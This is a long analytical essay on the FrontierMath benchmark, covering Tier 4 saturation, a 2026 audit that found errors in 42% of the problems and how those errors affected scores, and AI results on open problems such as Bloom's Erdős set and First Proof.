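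Epoch AI also reported that one author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had met the same question in his own research, where he did have to prove it, and a model that tried might have realised that the truth was subtler. Ono had noticed a milder form of this weakness. Models can usually skip the proof on FrontierMath without losing credit, but here they got no credit because the unproved assumption led to a wrong answer.

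Of the seven solved problems described here, models solved at least three in a way the problem's author hadn't planned. No author is reported to have found a correct answer reached through nonsensical reasoning. But the sample is small, and Epoch AI chose which reactions to publish. The sample also includes only problems that models had solved by March 2026, which were presumably the easier ones.

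### Fourteen months

Epoch AI published o4-mini's 6% score on Tier 4 in July 2025. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. The model solved 40 of the 41 private problems. Tier 4 therefore went from its first scores to saturation in about 14 months. Tiers 1 to 3, which were supposed to be easier, had taken about 22 months.

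The early forecasts for Tier 4 were good. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a small market with 11 traders, the favourite range for the end of 2025 was 10–20%, and the result was 19%. The later ones were not. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asked about the end of 2026, and in May of that year its 33 traders gave these chances:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Chance |
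|---|---|
| Below 50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 90% four months later. The traders bet on a benchmark with many faulty problems, and the market's rules allowed for a corrected version of comparable difficulty. Some of their error therefore came from the June correction rather than from misjudging the models.

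By then Tier 4 had also stopped being harder than the rest of FrontierMath for the best models. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%, and GPT-6 Astra about 94% and 98%. Tier 4 had only 41 problems, so the two newer models' slightly higher scores on it could be due to chance.

The set could no longer rank the leading models either. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem and Claude Fable 5 missed five, a difference of almost ten percentage points. If Fable also missed the problem that Astra missed, there were four problems that only one of them solved, and Astra solved all four. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one to solve each of those problems, and the same model would solve all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. That probability is too high for the result to be good evidence that Astra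 was better. The evidence is weaker still if the two models missed entirely different problems.

If Pak's estimate of 50 years did refer to Tier 4, he overestimated how long AI would take to solve even the problems he expected it to solve first. In January 2026, when the record was still 31%, Epoch AI began testing models on problems that no mathematician had solved.

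## The errors found in 42% of the problems

The near-perfect scores of mid-2026 came from a corrected version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the old problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores were higher across the board on the new version. The same models gained many points, so some of the apparent limits of AI were due to errors in the test.

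### From 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch AI knew from the start that some problems had errors. After the first round of peer review, second reviewers rechecked a random subsample. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting, an error rate they compared to ImageNet's. They promised more expert review and larger bounties for reporting mistakes.

The estimate hardly moved for a year and a half. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI cited a slightly higher estimate of 7%, and he knew of only about six uncorrected errors among the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Then on 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and said it would publish new scores once people had checked the flags thoroughly.

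A third of 350 problems is about 117. The final count, from Epoch AI's list of changes, was 147:

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 128/300 = 42.7% | 19/50 = 38% | 147/350 = 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Most of the faulty problems could be saved, although Epoch AI had to drop 14% of Tier 4.

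Bad luck in drawing the subsample can't explain why the first estimate was so low. Suppose the second reviewers had checked only 20 problems and would have caught every error. If 42% of the problems were faulty, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem would be

0.58²⁰ + 20 × 0.42 × 0.58¹⁹ = 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,500. The problems that Epoch AI added later can't explain it either. For the 180 problems of November 2024 to have had an error rate of 5%, they could have contained only nine of the 128 errors in Tiers 1 to 3. The other 119 would have to be among the 120 problems added in February 2025.

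The reviewers must have missed most of the errors. If 42% of the problems they read were faulty and they objected to 5%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight.

### What the errors looked like

The errors Burnham describes include fatal ambiguities in the question, mistakes in the stored answer and faults in the script that compares answers. Nearly all the problems are private, but a few of the errors are public.

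The best-known error was in Olli Järviniemi's sample problem, which asks how common certain primes are among all the primes. Mathematicians define such a proportion in an infinite set by counting up to some limit and then letting the limit grow. For example, 5 of the first 10 whole numbers are even, as are 50 of the first 100, so the proportion of even numbers is one half. The published problem put no limit on the primes it was counting, of which there are probably infinitely many. This was like calculating the proportion of even numbers by dividing the number of all even numbers by 100.

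This was the first of Epoch AI's public samples, and it had been online for four months when David Matolcsi reported the mistake. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he writes that he saw in five minutes that the problem made no sense, and that apparently nobody had reported this before. The obvious fix is to count only primes below the limit, but that makes another part of the definition pointless and isn't what Järviniemi had intended. Matolcsi could not work out the intended definition from the text.

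Järviniemi agreed that the formula was nonsense but thought it was too strong to call the whole problem nonsense. He had heard that models tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, so they seemed to have understood what he meant. An error in the question therefore doesn't always stop a solver from reaching the stored answer.

Epoch AI discovered in January 2026 that it had misstated another public problem, which it labels PLD1. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, giving 281718171540, but lost credit because the stored answer was for the question the author had meant to ask. Epoch AI corrected the wording but did not change the old scores on the public set, because that set is only for illustration.

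The same check found errors in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the checking script had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.2 at three effort settings, so Epoch AI regraded the existing answers. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch AI gave a corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. Together, the two corrections raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 4.2 percentage points.

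A wrong stored answer can also cause bad work to be marked correct. If the stored answer to the curve problem described earlier were the hasty solver's 5¹⁸ + 1, a model that extended the pattern from three small cases would get the point, while one that applied the Weil conjectures correctly would not.

### Why the reviewers missed so many

Epoch AI did not explain in its announcement why expert review had missed so many errors, but the way people made and checked the problems suggests some reasons.

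One difficulty is the time that checking takes. The only sure way to check an answer is to solve the problem independently. Järviniemi estimated five hours for his own problem. At that rate, one reviewer would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, for the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and no single reviewer knows all the fields. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but the reviewer can easily repeat the author's mistakes.

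The answer format is also unforgiving. If a research paper contains a small slip, its main theorem usually survives. A FrontierMath answer that is off by one is simply wrong. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the author has a 2.7% chance of making an uncorrected slip in each. The chance of a wrong answer is then

1 − 0.973²⁰ = 0.42

Real errors are less regular than this, and many were in the questions rather than the calculations. But even careful authors could have reached a total this high.

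Expertise may even have made faulty questions harder to notice, because a specialist who reads a garbled definition often sees what the author must have meant and carries on. That would help explain how the mistake in Järviniemi's problem got through peer review and then went unnoticed for four months in public.

Confidentiality also meant that very few people read the private problems. Publishing them would have helped people find errors, though probably less than one might hope, because mistakes in the public problems lasted a long time.

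The errors were also harder to find because the problems were so difficult for the models. People who run easier tests can find mistakes by looking for questions that strong solvers get "wrong". In November 2024 the models failed at least 98% of FrontierMath, so a failure was no reason to suspect the answer key, but by 2026 it was. If several models independently give the same twelve-digit answer, such as 281718171540, they have either made the same mistake or found the right answer, because they are very unlikely to match by chance. Epoch AI hasn't described how its AI-assisted review worked, but a model that can solve most of the problems is a better checker than one that can solve 2%.

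The fee for Tier 4 could have raised the error rate, since authors earned it for problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, and a model can match a wrong stored answer only by making the same mistake. For example, if 10 of 100 drafts are faulty and the model solves 18 of the 90 sound ones, the remaining 82 include all 10 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 10% to about 12%. That effect is small, and Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than Tiers 1 to 3, so the fee was probably not the main cause of the errors.

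### What the errors did to the scores

Let *e* be the share of problems on which a correct solution gets no credit. A perfect solver then scores

1 − e

With the 5% error rate estimated in 2024, the highest possible score would be 95%. If every error found in Tiers 1 to 3 kept a correct answer from getting credit, even a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 57.3% on those tiers.

Now take a model that can solve a share *s* of the problems when they are correct. If the faulty problems are about as hard as the others, its score will be

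s × (1 − e)

Dividing a model's old score by 1 − e therefore predicts its score after the correction. A few models have scores on both versions. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version. On the old Tier 4, The Decoder lists GPT-5.2 at 17%, and Epoch AI measured GPT-5 Pro at 13%. The new scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares the model with its rivals.

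| Model | Problems | v1 | Predicted for v2 | Actual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Tiers 1 to 3 | 40.3% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | 20% | 20% |

The predictions are surprisingly accurate for such a crude formula. Two miss, by three and five points, which is within the margin of error. The exact match for GPT-5 Pro is partly luck, because counting the problem that Epoch AI credited to it in January would raise its old score to 15% and the prediction to 24%. The tests may also have differed in their effort settings or token limits.

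GPT-5.2's gain on Tiers 1 to 3 is the most informative. Its score rose from 117 out of 290 problems to about 191 out of 285 after the corrections. Apart from luck, the roughly 74 extra successes must be among the 123 problems that Epoch AI corrected, because the rest of the new version is unchanged. Most of the errors had therefore kept the model from getting credit.

GPT-5.2's new score is 1.66 times its old one. Multiplying other scores by the same factor gives a rough idea of what those models would have scored on the corrected problems:

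| Date | Model | v1 | Estimate for v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 10% | 17% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | 48% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 63% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 83% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 87% |

The estimate for o3 is probably a little low, because Epoch AI tested it with the smaller token budget. Claude Fable 5 led the new version in June 2026 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, 35 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the old version a few months earlier. By the estimate in the last row, nearly all of that difference came from the correction.

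Models also made real progress on Tier 4. Epoch AI had measured GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% on the old version. Dividing that score by 0.62, the share of Tier 4 problems that were sound, gives about 60%, still far below Claude Fable 5's 88%.

### The problems that no model could solve in 2025

The correction also changes how to interpret Burnham's October 2025 study. Burnham allowed for errors in only 10% of the problems and judged another 20% too hard for the models of the time. Those models had failed 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in every run.

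The audit later found errors in 128 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. At most ten of those were public, so 118 to 128 of the private problems were faulty, about as many as the 125 that models had failed to solve. The two groups probably weren't identical, because models probably got credit on some faulty problems by giving the expected answer, as might have happened with Järviniemi's. If models had solved 20 of the faulty problems, the unsolved group would have contained 98 to 108 faulty problems and only 17 to 27 sound ones.

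The figure of 20 is invented, but models must have solved at least 56 of the faulty problems for those problems to make up less than half of the unsolved group. That is hard to believe given GPT-5.2's large gain from the correction.

Most of the ten unsolved problems that Burnham had GPT-5 attempt another 100 times each were probably faulty. More attempts would not have helped with a problem whose stored answer was wrong. Faulty problems may also partly explain why each doubling of GPT-5's runs brought smaller gains, since a model that has already solved 46% of a set has few problems left to solve if the maximum is about 57%.

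His headline, that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach, was therefore true of the uncorrected benchmark, but mostly for a different reason than the one he gave. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI had released to developers ten days before he published, later scored 56% in Epoch AI's tests on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. When he published, the record on the uncorrected version was just over half that.

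Some forecasts contained the same mistake. Epoch AI projected a score of 70%, and the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey expected 75%, but probably no model could have reached either score on the old problems, however good it was at mathematics.

### Low scores and rankings before the correction

Faulty problems can't explain why AI did so badly when FrontierMath came out. The best models of November 2024 scored 2%, and with a perfect answer key they would have scored about 3.5% (2% divided by 0.573). The errors mattered more as models improved, because they took away a fixed share of what a model would otherwise have scored. They lowered the 2% scores by about 1.5 points and GPT-5.2's score by about 27 points.

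The correction barely changed the order of the models, because a fault that stops one model from getting credit usually stops the others too. Epoch AI describes the rankings on the two versions as similar, and the few scores that can be compared agree. On both versions of Tier 4, GPT-5.2 was ahead of GPT-5 Pro, which was ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

But they would have had more trouble telling apart models of similar ability. Two models that differ by 10 points on sound problems would differ by fewer than 6 on the old Tiers 1 to 3, and each score would still have a standard error of about 3 points. By early 2026 the best models were also close to the highest score they could get, so even a large improvement could add only a few points.

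The ceiling formula can also be used to limit the error rate from a model's score. If a model scores *b*, at least that share of the problems can give credit, so *e* is at most 1 − *b*. The best score in November 2024 was 2%, which showed only that *e* was at most 98%. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems between them, so at most 43% were impossible to get right. The audit's figure of 42% is within that limit, but people had no reason to suspect that the true figure was close to it.

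The same reasoning is much more reassuring about the new version. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on Tiers 1 to 3, so at most 17 of the private problems in those tiers can be impossible to get credit for. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4, so a model has matched the stored answers to all 41 private problems.

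## Whether high scores mean AI can do mathematical research

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly every problem in the corrected FrontierMath. Kevin Buzzard had expected such a score to be the end for mathematicians, while Andrej Karpathy's remarks about closed problems implied that a model might reach one long before it could do research. People could test both ideas in 2026, because AI models began to attempt problems that no mathematician had solved.

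People who took rising scores as a sign that AI would do research made at least one good prediction. On 27 January, when the Tier 4 record was 31%, Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. Epoch already knew of a few small examples. Less than four months later, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture from 1946. In September, OpenAI also linked scores to research, announcing in one sentence that Astra had saturated Tier 4 and had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

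But the near-perfect scores came after the first big research results. The best published Tier 4 score was still 48% in the month the conjecture was settled. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). Astra's 98% score on Tier 4 came a month later.

Others think that problems with known answers are the wrong test. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that only open problems directly measure whether AI can advance a field. Each FrontierMath problem has already been solved by its contributor, so existing mathematics must be enough to solve it. Researchers don't know this about the problems they work on, and may spend a year trying to prove a false statement. FrontierMath also gives full marks for a correct number without a proof. In May 2026 Greg Burnham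 of Epoch AI argued that the old way of designing reasoning tests was obsolete.

### Unsolved problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's own alternative, FrontierMath: Open Problems, started in January 2026 with 14 problems that mathematicians had encountered in their research and failed to solve. The contributors estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for a 50% chance of solving each one. They guessed one to four weeks for the easiest problems and three to ten years for the hardest, but warned Epoch AI that these numbers might be no better than noise.

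Epoch AI chose unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so that it could grade answers nobody yet knows. In February it added the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, which is too many to try.

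In the first tests, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro, which set the Tier 4 record that same month, and to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both models could generally solve variants with known solutions, but they showed little promise on the open problems themselves. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

AI solved an open problem from FrontierMath in March. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes it as a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. He had rated the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest of four categories, below "solid result", "major advance" and "breakthrough".

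In July, Epoch AI removed this problem because it decided the problem had never been notable enough. It had already removed another problem that AI had solved, for much the same reason. To avoid changing its standards later, Epoch AI had listed in January the reasons it might discount a solution, such as a huge computer search or an earlier result that everyone had missed, but the list didn't include misjudging a problem's importance. The solutions are still valid, but they are weak evidence that AI can do research that mathematicians care about.

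The August results were stronger. A team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Huang and colleagues solved another problem from the January set, which Epoch AI had rated a "major advance". They had to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M₂₃. A polynomial's Galois group is the set of rearrangements of its roots that respect all the algebraic relations among them. Epoch AI first credited the humans, because one of them said it was practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several problems.

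Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score on Open Problems, because it retires each problem once anyone solves it. By the end of July the set had grown to 50. Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so even a perfect solver might finish only 30 to 45 of them.

### Ten unpublished proofs

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that people have already solved but asks for complete proofs. For its second round, in June 2026, ten researchers each supplied a question that they had answered in their own work and never published. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help. About thirty experts marked the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and each submission had two or three referees.

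The best system, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, let ChatGPT consult a "council" that also included Claude and Gemini. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that it solved six problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven, because some proofs were on the border between needing minor and major revisions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five. Three problems went unsolved by all four systems.

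OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 had solved about three-quarters of Tier 4. A score of four or five out of ten looks much worse, but with so few problems the difference could be luck. The result does answer part of David Matolcsi's 2025 objection. Earlier models could find numerical answers but couldn't write school-level proofs, while newer ones could write some research-level proofs.

Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team told Castelvecchi that the systems lacked one unexpected idea on some of the unsolved problems, and on others had the right plan but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Several systems solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper, copying its phrases line by line in places and never citing it.

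The systems' ability to keep working through long solutions also helped. In one case, an AI carried out a strategy that the problem's writers had considered and found too tedious. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still ended in a wrong answer.

The organisers tested only publicly available models. In the February trial round, which anyone could enter, the companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten of that round's problems and contrasts them with "short-answer or competition-style math", a category that includes FrontierMath.

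### Sixty-eight problems of Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. AI had been solving some of them since 2025, but many of those were obscure and turned out to be easy. For a fairer test, Bloom went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and chose those he considered the hardest and most interesting. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

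The result was FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't altered the statement.

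Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models that had scored between about 75% and 98% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra solved only two problems, and the 95% range around its score runs from about 1% to 10%. But further attempts showed that its lead was more than luck. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other four models had each failed both problems.

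With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more, bringing the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. One of them, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931, when he was 18. It is about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. A set of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 for the first example and 7/16 for the second. The best earlier construction had brought it down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as you like if the set is large enough.

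Another of the five is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph on *n* points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on *k* points. The case k = 3 is easy, because the only tree on three points is two edges that share a point, and a graph in which no two edges share a point has at most n/2 edges.

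Astra's general proof counts something in two ways. Take every possible ordering of the *n* points and count how many edges the first point in it has. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and a graph with *m* edges has 2m edge-ends, so the total is

2m(n − 1)!

Astra then showed, by an argument that builds up from smaller trees, that if some tree on *k* points is missing from the graph, the total can't be more than

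(k − 2)n!

Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than that must contain every such tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Mathematicians had missed it for 64 years, and Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

### The famous results of 2026

While Astra was scoring 3% on Bloom's list, AI was also solving some of the best-known problems in mathematics:

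| Date in 2026 | Result | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Internal OpenAI system |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Claude |

The unit distance problem is to arrange *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled grid, but an OpenAI model found arrangements that do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

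The Jacobian conjecture is that if a transformation of space given by polynomials changes every small volume by the same nonzero factor, other polynomials can undo it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him.

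For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's system proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a standard estimate. In October an internal OpenAI model proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8), which is 10¹⁴ for x = 10¹⁶. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which lowers the limit to roughly x^(1/2), or 10⁸ for the same *x*. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

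### How 3% and the Riemann hypothesis fit together

A low success rate still produces many solutions if the list of problems is long. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372, or about 234, have full solutions. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of them, within the 1–10% range for Astra on Bloom's list. At that rate, a list of 68 would yield about four solutions.

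The two lists aren't equally hard, and the October model was stronger than Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list (25%) as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five by the start of September. The count of 17 includes everyone's solutions, by people as well as AI, so it isn't a score for any one model. But it shows that 3% was out of date within weeks as a measure of what companies' best systems could do.

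Companies can also choose where to focus their effort. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, along with some easier problems. After the agents solved one of the easier problems, a question about fluids related to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. In a benchmark, every problem gets the same budget, however promising the early work looks. Companies also don't have to report their failures. OpenAI said that each of its ten results from August had cost less than $2,000, but Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

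The budget matters less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that to between $100 and $1,000, a range that includes Epoch AI's $300. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The Navier–Stokes proof was an exception. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found it 88 hours after the effort began, and puts the output for that problem at about 130 billion tokens.

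Astra's results also suggest that a somewhat larger budget would have helped only a little. Epoch AI tested it before OpenAI published its prices and accidentally let it spend up to about $570 per problem. With that budget it solved three problems instead of two. Epoch AI left out the extra one, the 1931 problem, because the solution cost $405.

Lean made the test harder in a way that has little to do with finding proofs. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but if nobody has written that theorem in Lean, the model has to prove it from scratch. OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. If Astra had found a proof like that during the test, it would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the Lean version and scored nothing. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof.

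These differences explain much of the gap between the benchmark and the headlines, but a gap remains between Tier 4 and Bloom's list. Astra scored 98% on hard problems with known answers but failed more than nine in ten of Bloom's important open problems. Most remained unsolved even after repeated attempts with larger budgets.

### Uneven ability

Daniel Litt, who doubted that benchmarks measure reasoning, argued in January 2026 that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time, strong at some tasks and weak at others. The attempts on Bloom's list fit this description. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts. If it had a 3% chance on every problem, the probability of this would be less than one in a billion. It also failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the problems, which would have a probability of about one in 190 under the same assumption. So Astra could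 reliably solve a few of the problems but had little chance of solving most of the others.

It is harder to say what separates the two groups. Epoch AI had worried that AI might be especially good at problems that ask for a concrete object, such as a matrix or a counterexample. The October results are evidence against a strong version of this idea, since only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples and most were general proofs.

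Another possibility is that AI does well where existing techniques are enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Williams's comment about the unsolved First Proof problems is consistent with this. But it is hard to distinguish a new idea from a clever use of old ones. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture uses only counting and induction, which every mathematics student learns, yet generations of specialists hadn't thought of it.

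Litt said of the August announcement, "It's a big deal," according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

### Finding questions and understanding answers

In all these tests, a person had already chosen the question and stated it precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Litt often finds it much harder to formulate the key lemmas, the smaller results on the way to a theorem, than to prove them. He describes his research as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't understand, with problem-solving secondary. A model could therefore solve all 68 of Bloom's problems without showing that it can do the part of his job that Litt often finds harder. An AI that solves a long problem presumably does find useful lemmas along the way, so the tests may measure some of this skill indirectly, but they don't measure whether a model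 can decide what is worth studying.

In September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, objected more broadly in a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics.

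The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, was an extreme example of what worried them, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers the next day. He did not release a version that people can read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

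People can supply the understanding later. While trying to follow Astra's solution to the 1931 problem, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found the argument more natural that way. He has written informal accounts of all five solutions but regards them as placeholders until experts write proper papers. He expects it to take some time to understand one of the five, a proof of a conjecture about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern.
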